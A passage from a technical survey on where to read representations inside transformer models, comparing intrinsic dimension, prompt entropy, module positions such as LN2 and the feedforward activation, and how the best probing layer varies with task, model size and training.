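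Intrinsic dimension is another measure of compression, and the length of the first token's vector affects it much less. It is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point among its neighbours. For example, a thread coiled to fill a three-dimensional box still has an intrinsic dimension of one.

A common estimator uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r1, and its second-nearest, r2. If the points are evenly spread locally in d dimensions, the probability that r2/r1 exceeds x is x⁻ᵈ. The median ratio is then 2 in one dimension but only about 1.04 in 20, because in many dimensions a point's nearest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance. Solving for the most likely d across N points gives

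d = N / Σ log(r2/r1)

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, applied this to protein models from the ESM-2 family and to image GPT, averaging the token vectors of each protein or picture. In both, the dimension rose to a peak in the early layers and then fell. The peak in ESM-2 was between 20 and 32, depending on the model's size. The dimension then dropped to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the network, and rose again at the end.

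They measured content by checking whether a point's nearest neighbours shared its label. In ESM-2, the label was a protein's superfamily, and they excluded close relatives. About 80% of neighbours matched in the low-dimensional layers, compared with 40% in the last hidden layer. In the largest image GPT, the share of neighbours from the same ImageNet category peaked at 35%, at about 40% depth, where the dimension had a local minimum of 22. Content was therefore clearest after the peak in dimension.

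Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, reached a different conclusion for language. They studied five decoders with about 7 to 8 billion parameters and 32 layers each, using the last token's vector from each of tens of thousands of 20-word passages. In four models, the dimension was high from about layer 6 or 7 until around layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it was high from layer 17 to 23. Randomly shuffled text didn't produce the peak, so the peak depends on the text's structure, whereas a massive activation on a fixed start marker can't.

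Probes for word order and for whether a sentence made sense generally reached their highest accuracy, or close to it, within this high-dimensional phase, as did linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments. Accuracy then stayed roughly level through the later layers instead of peaking in the middle. Among surface details, by contrast, information about sentence length faded with depth, while information about which words had occurred declined and then partly returned.

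Cheng and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Valeriani and colleagues partly because of the methods used. They trained probes on last-token vectors, whereas Valeriani and colleagues compared the nearest neighbours of averaged vectors. A trained probe can ignore directions that are irrelevant to the label, but every direction affects the distance between neighbours. A probe could therefore read the label from a high-dimensional layer even if irrelevant variation determined which points were closest. If later layers shrink that variation, nearest neighbours would share a label more often, while the probe's accuracy would hardly change. Running both tests on the same vectors would show whether this explains the disagreement.

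### Low entropy and high dimension in the same layers

Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B appear in both the entropy and the intrinsic-dimension studies, and many of their layers have both low entropy and high dimension. Both results can hold because the studies describe different sets of points. Prompt entropy compares the tokens of one text, including the first. Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of thousands of texts, so their points didn't include a massive activation at the first token. Each text can have one token whose vector is far longer than the rest, while the last tokens of different texts vary in many ways.

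The two measures can also rank two sets of points in opposite orders. Points that fill a flat rectangle, centred on the origin and ten times as long as it is wide, have an intrinsic dimension of two. Their entropy is only 0.056 nats, because about 99% of their squared length lies along one direction. Points on a circle have a lower intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle locates each of them, but a higher entropy of 0.69 nats. The rankings differ because entropy depends on how far the points extend in each direction, while intrinsic dimension depends on how they are arranged locally.

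"Compression" can therefore mean that one vector dominates the others in a prompt, or that representations of different texts vary along fewer dimensions. Only the second meaning directly concerns how texts differ, and in decoders the probes first do well in the high-dimensional phase.

### Choosing a layer without labels

For cases where labels are scarce, Valeriani and colleagues propose choosing a layer where the intrinsic dimension reaches a local minimum after its first peak. This worked well for the protein models, where any layer on the long plateau was much better than the last layer. It also identified the layer with the best neighbours in the larger image GPTs. A preliminary test on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 found two minima, and the sentiment of sentences was clearest at the first.

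The rule is less useful when performance levels off. In most of Cheng and colleagues' results, a layer after the first peak would be a safe choice, but so would the final layer. One of their models, OLMo, has a second peak as high as the first, and its accuracy on some tasks was highest there, so the rule would select too early a layer for those tasks. Intrinsic dimension seems better at ruling out the earliest layers than at finding the best one.

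Prompt entropy is a worse guide, because one token can determine it. Anyone who uses it should at least compute it without the first token as well. Even then, it isn't clear whether a drop in entropy is a reason to choose a layer or to avoid it. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (Tai, 2025) used related measures to choose a layer of Evo, a model trained on DNA. At layer 11, the vectors collapsed into fewer directions, a few tokens became much longer than the rest, and results varied more between random seeds. Tai therefore chose layer 10, the last one before the compression, although under the theory of mixing, compressing and refining, a layer within the compression would be the better choice.

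## Where inside a transformer block to read

Vectors from the same block can have very different properties, as the dip in prompt entropy showed. Besides the choice of layer, the choice of vector within a block may therefore matter too.

### Eight places in one block

Let x be a token's vector as it enters the block. The block then takes eight steps:

| Place | Output | What the step does |
|---|---|---|
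| First normalization (LN1) | n = norm(x) | Gives the vector a standard length |
| Attention (MHA) | a | Collects information from the tokens' normalized vectors |
| First residual sum (RC1) | r = x + a | Adds it to the token's own vector |
| Second normalization (LN2) | m = norm(r) | Gives the sum a standard length |
| First feedforward layer (FC1) | u = W1 m | Maps it linearly to a longer vector |
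| Activation (Act) | v = σ(u) | Applies a non-linear function to each entry |
| Second feedforward layer (FC2) | f = W2 v | Maps it linearly back to the original width |
| Second residual sum (RC2) | r + f | Produces the block's output |

W1 and W2 are weight matrices, and σ is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Many newer models use a gated version, in which v is σ(W1 m) multiplied entry by entry with W3 m, the output of a second linear map. RC2 is the residual stream that most layer comparisons use.

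Odonnat and colleagues trained more than 144,000 probes to compare all eight places at every depth. They used 18 datasets for their 15 image models and, for their nine language models, 24 classification tasks from MTEB(Multilingual), which cover 31 languages. Their gain over the final layer depends on the module m as well as the depth l:

g(l, m) = accuracy(l, m) − accuracy(100%, RC2)

They compare three maxima of this gain:

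- **Layer gain:** the maximum of g(l, RC2) over all depths.
- **Module gain:** the maximum of g(100%, m) over the eight modules of the last block.
- **Joint gain:** the maximum of g(l, m) over all depths and modules.

The joint gain can't be smaller than the other two, because its search includes all their candidates. In a 24-layer model, that search covers 192 places, compared with 24 for the layer gain, so this upper bound also reflects more chance variation.

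### Language models: the second normalization

The best place to read was LN2 in eight of the nine language models and FC1 in the other, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. LN2 worked best at depths between about 50% and 70%, so Odonnat and colleagues also tested a fixed rule of reading LN2 at 60% depth. The table shows average accuracy at the final layer and the change in percentage points from reading elsewhere.

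| Model | Final layer | Residual stream at 60% | LN2 at 60% | Best place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5% | +0.6 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6% | +0.1 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6% | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9% | +0.8 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1% | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
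| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | +0.8 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |

Moving the probe to 60% depth made little difference when it read the residual stream, but reading LN2 at that depth gained at least two points in every model. On average, this fixed rule recovered 86% of the joint gain, while reading the residual stream recovered 39% even with the best layer chosen in hindsight.

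Odonnat and colleagues evaluated the rule on the same models and tasks it came from, so it still needs to be tested on new ones. The gains are so consistent that they are unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact depth may not hold for other models and tasks.

The final layer was still better on some tasks. Averaged over the models, LN2 at 60% was 2.7 points worse than the final layer at detecting Korean sarcasm and 2.2 points worse at sorting tweets by topic. It was 10.9 points better on a set of Polish reviews and 8.9 points better on Bulgarian store reviews.

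Reading from a different place in the block raised Gemma 3 12B's average score to 64.2%, about the same as the 64.4% for EmbeddingGemma, the official embedding model trained from Gemma 3. Gemini Embedding, a closed commercial model, still scored much higher, at 71.6%. This comparison covers only classification with a trained probe, not search or clustering.

### Image models: the feedforward activation

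In image models, the best place to read was most often in the last block, but usually not at its output. Act was the best module in 64.8% of the 270 model-dataset pairs. LN2 was next at 9.3%, and RC2 was best in 5.9%.

Odonnat and colleagues therefore made reading the last block's Act their fixed rule for images. It beat the usual final-layer output in 63.7% of the pairs and recovered 42% of the joint gain on average. Choosing the best layer recovered 32% in the residual stream and 78% in Act. The table gives average accuracy for the 307-million-parameter model in each family.

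| Model | Final layer (RC2) | FC1, last block | Act, last block | Best place for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 66.0% | 64.3% | 68.2% | 70.3% |
| DINOv2 | 78.0% | 77.7% | 79.3% | 80.4% |
| DINOv3 | 79.8% | 79.1% | 80.2% | 81.5% |
| AIMv2 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 80.2% | 81.2% |

The rule is riskier than these averages suggest, because it lowered average accuracy in four of the 15 models. In the 86-million-parameter ViT, accuracy fell from 61.8% to 55.2%. Act often beat the usual output in that model too, but in earlier blocks.

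### Harder datasets and longer pretraining

The joint gain was larger on datasets where final-layer probes made more errors. Odonnat and colleagues define a dataset's transfer difficulty as the average error of these probes across all 15 models, and this difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the joint gain.

Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a model that already gets 99.7% of flowers right can't gain more than 0.3 points. The pattern can reverse when gains are measured as the share of errors removed. For the 307-million-parameter ViT, reading from the best place removed about half of the errors on flowers, where accuracy rose from 89.9% to 95.3%, but less than a tenth of them on infographics, where accuracy rose from 23.9% to 31.1%.

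Odonnat and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, in which they trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on versions with increasingly severe noise, blur, snow and loss of contrast. As the corruption became more severe, the joint gain grew and the best place to read moved to earlier layers. More room for improvement could explain the larger gain but not the shift to earlier layers.

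The gain was smaller in families with more pretraining. Reading from the best place removed 15.7% of the errors for ViT, which processed about 0.25 trillion image tokens in pretraining, 12.1% for DINOv2 (1.75 trillion), 10.8% for AIMv2 (3.15 trillion) and 7.6% for DINOv3 (3.9 trillion). But these are only four families, and they also differ in architecture, training objective and data. Odonnat and colleagues warn that their findings on difficulty and scale are observational, not causal.

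### The best module can depend on the shift

Their earlier paper, *Layer by layer, module by module* (March 2026), compared the same eight places in the 86-million-parameter ViT whose late layers did worse on unfamiliar images. The table gives each module's accuracy at its best layer.

| Dataset | LN1 | MHA | RC1 | LN2 | FC1 | Act | FC2 | RC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 96.6 | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 96.6 |
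| Pets | 88.4 | 88.3 | 89.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 83.5 | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 92.3 | 85.3 | 90.0 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.4 | 67.3 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 69.8 | 60.9 | 69.6 |
| Altered contrast | 78.1 | 74.6 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 78.0 |
| Snow | 67.3 | 66.2 | 68.1 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 69.3 | 61.5 | 67.7 |
| Motion blur | 66.9 | 64.3 | 68.5 | 67.8 | 66.8 | 71.2 | 60.9 | 67.8 |
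| Speckle noise | 59.8 | 61.9 | 60.3 | 60.0 | 59.9 | 63.4 | 58.0 | 59.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 57.7 | 60.4 | 59.1 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 61.9 | 56.7 | 58.2 |
| Clip art | 47.7 | 43.8 | 48.7 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 49.3 | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Sketches | 32.4 | 31.0 | 33.3 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 34.9 | 28.5 | 33.0 |

Act was best on the seven datasets of corrupted photographs, clip art and sketches, and clearly worst on flowers, pets and CIFAR-10. FC2 was worst on the other eight, although the paper's text says 10 out of 12, which doesn't match its table. The paper recommends LN2 when the shift is weak, but LN2 was only level with several other modules in that case.

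Act's poor results on the familiar datasets must come from how the probe was fitted, for example from its penalty on large weights or from overfitting, and not from missing information. FC2 is a linear map of Act, so for every linear probe on FC2 there is one on Act that makes the same predictions. Yet the best FC2 probe was almost five points more accurate on CIFAR-10. Part of the apparent effect of distribution shift may therefore come from how well the fitting procedure suits each module.

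### Does normalization explain the gain?

Normalization changes how much each token counts when a probe uses the average of all token vectors. Suppose a text has ten tokens, nine with vectors of length 1 and one with a vector of length 21. The long vector supplies 70% of the total length. If normalization gives all ten vectors the same length, it supplies 10%.

Odonnat and colleagues leave start markers out of the average, so massive activations on those tokens can't be the reason here. But if a tokenizer adds no start marker, the massive activation may fall on an ordinary word, which stays in the average.

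The March results fit this account. That experiment read a single special token, so there was nothing to average, and normalization should have mattered little. RC1 and LN2 are the same sum before and after normalization. Their scores differed by less than one point on every dataset, and neither was consistently better.

For language models, LN2 at 60% depth differs from the residual stream at the same depth both in being normalized and in coming before the block's feedforward module. A score for RC1 at that depth would separate the effects of these two differences, but Odonnat and colleagues don't give one.

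LN2's position, after attention and before the feedforward module, could matter on its own. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions that the vectors occupy, at the most compressed depth of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Attention raised it by 5.4% on average and the feedforward module lowered it by 6.6%. Both models showed this rise and fall on all three datasets. However, the changes are small, and a higher rank doesn't by itself make a label easier to read.

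Normalized features may also be easier to fit. For images, Odonnat and colleagues standardized every feature before training the probe. They describe no such step for language, where the probe had only 8 to 16 examples per label and at most 100 iterations. A probe on the residual stream could therefore be harder to fit because the entries have very different sizes. Repeating the language experiment with standardized features would show how much of the gain remains.

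Normalization can explain at most part of the benefit, because depth matters too. LN2 in the last block is one of the candidates for the module gain, yet that gain was no larger than the layer gain in eight of the nine language models. The full benefit required both an earlier layer and a different module.

### Does width explain the gain?

In the 307-million-parameter ViT, the residual stream has 1,024 entries and Act has 4,096. A linear probe for a 100-class task therefore has 102,500 parameters on the residual stream and 409,700 on Act, so Act might do better just because its probe is more flexible.

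Odonnat and colleagues used FC1 as a control because it is as wide as Act. In all four 307-million-parameter models, FC1 in the last block did worse than the usual output, while Act did better. They conclude that width alone can't explain the gain.

The control is weaker than it looks because FC1 is a linear map of LN2. Its 4,096 entries therefore vary in at most 1,024 directions, and a linear probe can't express anything on FC1 that it couldn't express on LN2. The experiment shows that redundant entries don't help, but not whether 4,096 non-redundant entries would help regardless of what the model had learned.

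The non-linear step can make new information readable. In the two-sign example, suppose FC1 contains x1 + x2 and −x1 − x2, and the activation sets negative numbers to zero. If the signs agree, one entry becomes 2 and the other 0, and if they differ, both are 0. A linear probe can now read the product from the sum of the two entries, which no linear probe could do from FC1.

A random matrix followed by the same activation could do this too. Applying one to LN2 and probing the result would show how much of Act's advantage comes from training. Reducing Act to 1,024 entries, as Uselis and Oh did with the layers of a ResNet, would test width more directly. Odonnat and colleagues also cite *Head2Toe* (2022) as evidence that having more features doesn't help by itself, but they acknowledge that its method combines features from across the network.

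Differences between models provide some evidence against width as the explanation. In the four AIMv2 models, Act is less than three times as wide as the residual stream, and reading it in the last block raised average accuracy in all four. Reading it there lowered average accuracy in four other models, and in three of those Act is four times as wide as the residual stream.

### Reading the attention module

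A vector narrower than the residual stream can also give better results. Inside the attention module, each token has a value vector, a linear map of LN1 that other tokens receive when they attend to it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, averaged these vectors over tokens and several layers and compared them with averages of the residual stream, using separate data to choose the layers for both. On 14 MTEB tasks, Llama 2 7B scored 52.3 with value vectors and 33.1 with the residual stream. Qwen3 8B scored 51.6 and 32.9, although its value vectors have only 1,024 entries and its residual stream has 4,096.

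A gap of 19 points is probably due as much to a poor residual-stream average as to good value vectors. On SciFact, a search task, Llama 2's residual stream scored 0.26 out of 100 and its value vectors scored 54.6. A score so close to zero suggests that something common to all texts dominated the embeddings. A massive activation at the start marker would have this effect if the average included that token. It would hardly affect the value vectors, because the first token's value vector is close to zero. On emotion classification, which uses a trained probe, the gap was only about one point in both models.

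Results for the attention module's output are less consistent. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained probes for kinds of harmful content in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes on the attention output had an accuracy of 0.90 on ordinary test data and 0.65 on unfamiliar data, compared with 0.89 and 0.60 for probes on the residual stream.

The order reverses for labels that concern the token itself. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained probes to identify a word's dictionary form and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. The probes were more accurate on the residual stream than on the attention output at nearly all depths. In the middle layers, accuracy on the dictionary form was about 0.6 to 0.9 with the residual stream and 0.2 to 0.4 with the attention output. This makes sense because the residual sum carries a token's own vector forward, while the attention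 output contains only what the module has gathered from the context.

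## How the best layer moves with scale, training length and task

In recent language models, the best layer for classifying texts is about 50% to 70% of the way through the network. This range comes from fully trained models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For other labels, the best layer can be well before or after it. The effects of model size and training length are less certain, because some of the main experiments used proxies such as entropy instead of task scores.

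### Syntax and meaning in BERT

Older language software analysed parts of speech first, then grammar, then meaning. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order. They froze the network and trained probes on eight labelling tasks. Parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

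They didn't get this order by comparing single layers. Each probe received a weighted mixture of all layers up to layer l, and Δ_l is the rise in score when layer l joined the mixture. The "expected layer" of a task is then

Σ l · Δ_l / Σ Δ_l

with both sums starting at layer 1. Suppose two tasks both reach their top score when layer 16 joins. In one, 80% of the improvement comes at layer 2 and 20% at layer 16, so the expected layer is 4.8. In the other, the shares are reversed and the expected layer is 13.2. A low value can therefore mean only that many examples are easy. Tenney and colleagues found that most examples in the 24-layer BERT were already correct within the first seven layers, and they put this down to shallow shortcuts.

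The other measure, the average layer weighted by the learned mixing weights, gave the same order. But for some tasks about meaning, the weights were almost uniform. Uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 average to 12, so for those tasks the average doesn't show which layers are most useful.

The order also did not hold for some sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first classified "toronto" as a place. They reclassified it as an organisation, the sports team, only after they had identified it as the one getting "smoked".

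*Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) probed each layer separately. For tasks about two words, a linear probe received both words' vectors and their entry-by-entry product. In BERT, probe accuracy peaked at nearly the same depth for grammatical and semantic links between words, and clearly later only for coreference. In the OpenAI transformer, a left-to-right language model from 2018, it peaked earliest for coreference. That model's final layer scored 70.4 on coreference, below the 73.0 of GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context.

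The ordering of syntax before semantics has met several other objections:

- Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the work of Tenney and colleagues and a related study by Jawahar and colleagues. They concluded that the separation into layers "lacks conclusive empirical support". Their own probe also took token positions, training rounds and random seeds into account, and revealed stronger regularities than depth did.
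- *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) repeated Jawahar and colleagues' tests on models pretrained on text with shuffled words. The model trained on normal text did better than these on only one of five semantic tasks. The tests may therefore mostly measure which words occur. They covered only the final layer, so they cast doubt on what the tasks measure rather than on where scores peak.
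- *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) found that the random seed could decide which of two layers looked better. Layer 1 beat layer 2 by 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed and lost by 97.38% to 97.48% with another.

Researchers agree more about where BERT encodes syntax than about where it encodes meaning. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) reports a wide consensus that syntactic information is most prominent in the middle layers. *BERTnesia* (2021) cites conflicting findings on semantic information, with some studies placing it near the end of the model and others finding it spread evenly across the layers.

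The best layer can differ even within one task. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) compared BERTje, a Dutch BERT, with a multilingual one. Both roughly followed the order that Tenney and colleagues reported. In part-of-speech tagging, scores on function words such as pronouns rose over the first six layers and then levelled off, while scores on adjectives and adverbs fell in later layers. The probes were right at every layer of both models for 85% of the test words, so any difference between layers came from the remaining 1,720 words.

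### Easy concepts and answers not yet written

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose in *Exploring Concept Depth* that language models acquire simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. Their probes did well on simpler tasks early in the network, while harder tasks typically needed deeper layers. But the layer where a probe first does well isn't necessarily the best one. If an easy label becomes readable at 20% depth and stays equally readable to the end, its early appearance is no reason to avoid the final layer.

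A label can also concern text that the model has not written yet. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers trained a small non-linear probe on each layer to predict the final answer from a single token's vector. Across 12 tasks, accuracy peaked between the middle layers and the last layer.

On some of these tasks, the token's position mattered far more than the layer. When the task was to determine whether a digit occurred an even or odd number of times, the probe's accuracy stayed near chance until the model had counted the last digit, then exceeded 90%. Probing another layer before that point would probably not have helped, because the model had not yet computed the answer.

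### Speech and brain activity

In speech models, the last layers partly return to the kind of content found in earlier ones. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021) examined the layers of wav2vec 2.0, a model that learns from untranscribed recordings by identifying the right sound unit for each hidden stretch. *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022), a review, gives the order as acoustic detail, then phonetic classes, then word meaning, and finally phonetic and acoustic detail again. This return fits the training objective, since the output has to match a unit computed from a short stretch of sound.

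*Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (2022) extended the work to 11 models. It used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of a layer's entries that correlate most strongly with weighted sums of the label's entries. Phonetic and word content peaked in different layers in different models, and the patterns were related to the pretraining objective. This measure is a proxy, but the researchers also checked it against tasks and found that layers with more word content gave better results on spoken language understanding.

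However, the training objective may matter less than is often assumed. HuBERT, another speech model, trains in rounds, and each round predicts clusters of the previous round's representations. *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) attributes the difference between the two models to these rounds.

Brain activity can serve as a label too. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared models with brain scans of people reading, listening or watching. In 22 of them, researchers fitted a linear map from a layer's representations to the scans and measured how well its predictions correlated with the recorded activity. Intermediate layers usually did best, but the best layer's position varied widely. In two models that handle pictures and text, middle layers best matched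 higher visual regions and later layers best matched early visual regions, so model depth didn't simply follow the brain's order of processing. López-Cardona and colleagues warn that the studies differ in data and methods, so these patterns are qualitative.

The table gives the best layers as relative depth. Where a source names a range, so does the table.

| Model and number of layers | Task | Best layer | Relative depth | Source |
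|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 12 | Kind of grammatical link | 8 | 67% | Liu and colleagues |
| BERT-base, 12 | Kind of semantic link | 8 | 67% | Liu and colleagues |
| BERT-base, 12 | Coreference | 11 | 92% | Liu and colleagues |
| BERT-large, 24 | Kind of grammatical link | 16 | 67% | Liu and colleagues |
| BERT-large, 24 | Kind of semantic link | 15 | 63% | Liu and colleagues |
| BERT-large, 24 | Coreference | 21 | 88% | Liu and colleagues |
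| OpenAI transformer, 12 | Kind of grammatical link | 8 | 67% | Liu and colleagues |
| OpenAI transformer, 12 | Kind of semantic link | 7 | 58% | Liu and colleagues |
| OpenAI transformer, 12 | Coreference | 5 | 42% | Liu and colleagues |
| BERT-base, 12 | Depth of words in the syntax tree | 6–9 | 50–75% | *A Primer in BERTology* |
| BERT-large, 24 | Depth of words in the syntax tree | 14–19 | 58–79% | *A Primer in BERTology* |
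| BERTje and multilingual BERT, 12 | Part of speech | 5–9 | 42–75% | de Vries and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B, 64 | Final answer during reasoning | 48 (layer chosen for analysis) | 75% | Xu, Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B after reasoning training, 28 | Final answer during reasoning | 21 (layer chosen for analysis) | 75% | Xu, Yu and colleagues |
| LLaMA | Brain activity | Not given | Relatively early | López-Cardona and colleagues |
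| OPT | Brain activity | Not given | About 75% | López-Cardona and colleagues |
| Whisper's encoder | Brain activity | Last | 100% | López-Cardona and colleagues |

Some of these peaks mean little because other layers score almost as high. BERT-base's coreference score peaked at 76.9 at layer 11 (92% depth), but was 76.8 at the final layer and 76.1 at layer 4.

### Larger models

Going from BERT-base to BERT-large doubled the number of layers but hardly changed the relative depth of the peaks. Tenney and colleagues also found that information for a given task sat at roughly the same relative depth in both sizes. The gain over the final layer did change, as Liu and colleagues' scores show:

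| Task | Base, final layer | Base, best layer | Large, final layer | Large, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical link or none | 85.9 | 88.8 | 83.2 | 89.6 |
| Kind of grammatical link | 94.8 | 95.9 | 91.1 | 96.2 |
| Semantic link or none | 82.7 | 86.7 | 78.2 | 88.1 |
| Kind of semantic link | 90.1 | 93.2 | 86.0 | 93.9 |
| Coreference | 76.8 | 76.9 | 79.4 | 81.1 |

The gain more than doubled on every task. The larger model's best layers encode links between words better than the smaller model's, but its final layer encodes them less well, so comparing only final layers would make the larger model look worse. On coreference, BERT-large did no better than BERT-base's best layer until layer 17, then improved by five points over the next four layers. A larger model's late layers can thus make a label easier to read than any layer of a smaller model does.

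This comparison covers only one pair of models, and BERT-large also has wider vectors. In the newer language models that Odonnat and colleagues studied, the gain from using the best place in the network grew with model size for Qwen3 and Llama 3, but not steadily for Gemma 3.

The best layer doesn't always stay at the same relative depth either. Liu and colleagues tested two-layer and four-layer versions of ELMo, an older model whose recurrent layers process text one word at a time. The first recurrent layer was consistently the best in both versions, so the best layer's relative depth fell from 50% in the shorter network to 25% in the longer one.

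Recent studies report scores for models of several sizes but don't settle how the best layer's position changes with size. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave". A probe had to identify who would leave, which is John in this sentence but Mary in "John told Mary to leave". Probe accuracy stayed high through the final layers, with no marked decline. The best probe reached 83% in the small instruction-tuned model and 100% in the large one.

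These figures are upper bounds because they come from the best of many probes on only 48 test items. They still show that a probe can recover the right answer from a model's layers even when the model doesn't give that answer. On a version of the test restricted to sentences like the one with "promised", the 14-billion-parameter model chose the right answer only 58% of the time, though a probe could recover it every time.

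Xu, Yu and colleagues used the same relative depth, 75%, in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. But they chose this depth for their analysis, and it is not a precise estimate of where the best layer is. The models also differ in generation and training.

The Pythia experiments of Skean and colleagues cover a wider range of sizes, from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, but do not include task scores for each size. In larger models, prompt entropy dipped further in the middle layers, the path from one token's representation to the next turned less sharply, and representations were more robust to typing errors. Skean and colleagues see this as a reason performance often peaks in the middle layers.

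A deeper entropy dip or greater robustness in a larger model isn't enough evidence that its middle layers have become more useful. The deeper dip may only mean that the first token's vector is longer relative to the others. And across the layers of Pythia 410M, greater robustness, as measured by LiDAR, was associated with lower task scores.

### Longer pretraining

Skean and colleagues also measured Pythia 410M at checkpoints from the first training step to the last, step 143,000. The middle layers changed most, with their prompt entropy continuing to fall and their token paths becoming smoother. The earliest layers changed little after the initial phase. These measures are again proxies, and the falling entropy could partly reflect the growth of a massive activation. Layers that change a lot also needn't become the best ones for any task.

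Some more direct evidence comes from using a language model's layers to predict brain activity. López-Cardona and colleagues describe work by Antonello and Cheng, who divide the layers into an early phase that composes meaning and a later one that makes predictions. The middle layers matched brain activity best, and the composing phase took up fewer layers as training went on. This suggests that the best layer could move earlier with training.

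In the table, LLaMA peaks earlier than OPT, which fits this pattern. LLaMA trained on more text, and the researchers who compared the two suggested this as a reason for the difference. But the models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training length.

The evidence here is limited. A better test would be to evaluate every layer of each Pythia checkpoint on the same labelled tasks, using separate data to choose the best layer. The checkpoints already exist, so this would need no new pretraining.

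### Fine-tuning and reasoning training

Training on the downstream task tends to make the late layers more useful for it. *BERTnesia* cites work showing that the last layers of a fine-tuned BERT contain the most task-specific knowledge. López-Cardona and colleagues report a similar effect in speech models fine-tuned on brain scans, where the late layers strongly matched the brain's language regions while the early layers remained acoustic.

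Instruction tuning has less consistent effects. Lu and colleagues found that after tuning, the best probe's accuracy fell from 94% to 83% in the smallest Qwen3 and from 81% to 63% in the smallest Llama 3.2, but rose from 60% to 67% in Gemma 4. With 48 items, these changes amount to five, nine and three answers. They also ran a preliminary experiment that replaced activations at individual layers. In instruction-tuned models, the layer that mattered for the output head's readout came about ten layers after the one that mattered for the probe. The best layer for a probe may therefore differ from the one that matters for the output head's readout.

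Entropy doesn't help predict the effects of fine-tuning. In Skean and colleagues' experiments, unsupervised embedding training raised Llama 3's prompt entropy, while the version with added supervised training had lower entropy than the original, but both versions became more robust to typing errors.

They also compared Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 2.5-Math, which had further training on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning. The maths model had higher entropy, which they interpret as keeping more context for reasoning. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasoning training from that of extra maths text, and it includes no task scores by layer. Xu, Yu and colleagues report scores by layer for a model after reasoning training but not before, so we can't tell whether its best layer moved.

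### Guessing the best layer before measuring

The layer two thirds of the way up a transformer is a good first guess at the best one for tasks that test links between words. Liu and colleagues report results on six such tests for BERT-base, BERT-large and the OpenAI transformer. In their tables, the layer at 67% depth scores an average of 0.15 points below the best layer, and never more than 0.72 below. The final layer scores an average of 4.0 points below the best, and up to 9.9 below. The guess fits these models partly because it came from the same results, but the results are similar for the 12-layer and 24-layer networks.

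The guess is less reliable when the label changes. The depths in the table range from 42% to 100%, and the four-layer ELMo did best at 25% depth. Late layers are a better starting point when the model has already been fine-tuned for the label, and an early layer may be best in recurrent networks.

Even in a familiar model, defaulting to the layer two-thirds of the way through can be worse than using the final layer. For coreference in BERT-large, the layer at 67% depth scored 75.2, the final layer 79.4 and the best layer 81.1.

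## Learned mixtures of layers

Because the best depth varies so much between tasks, people often use a layer mixture, which combines the representations from several layers, usually with weights learned from the downstream task's labels. This removes the need to pick a layer in advance. However, the learned weights are easy to misread, and a mixture doesn't always beat one well-chosen layer.

### The scalar mix

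Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known mixture in *Deep contextualized word representations*, the paper that presented ELMo. For each token, it computes

h_mix = γ · Σ s_l h_l, where s_l = exp(a_l) / Σ_j exp(a_j)

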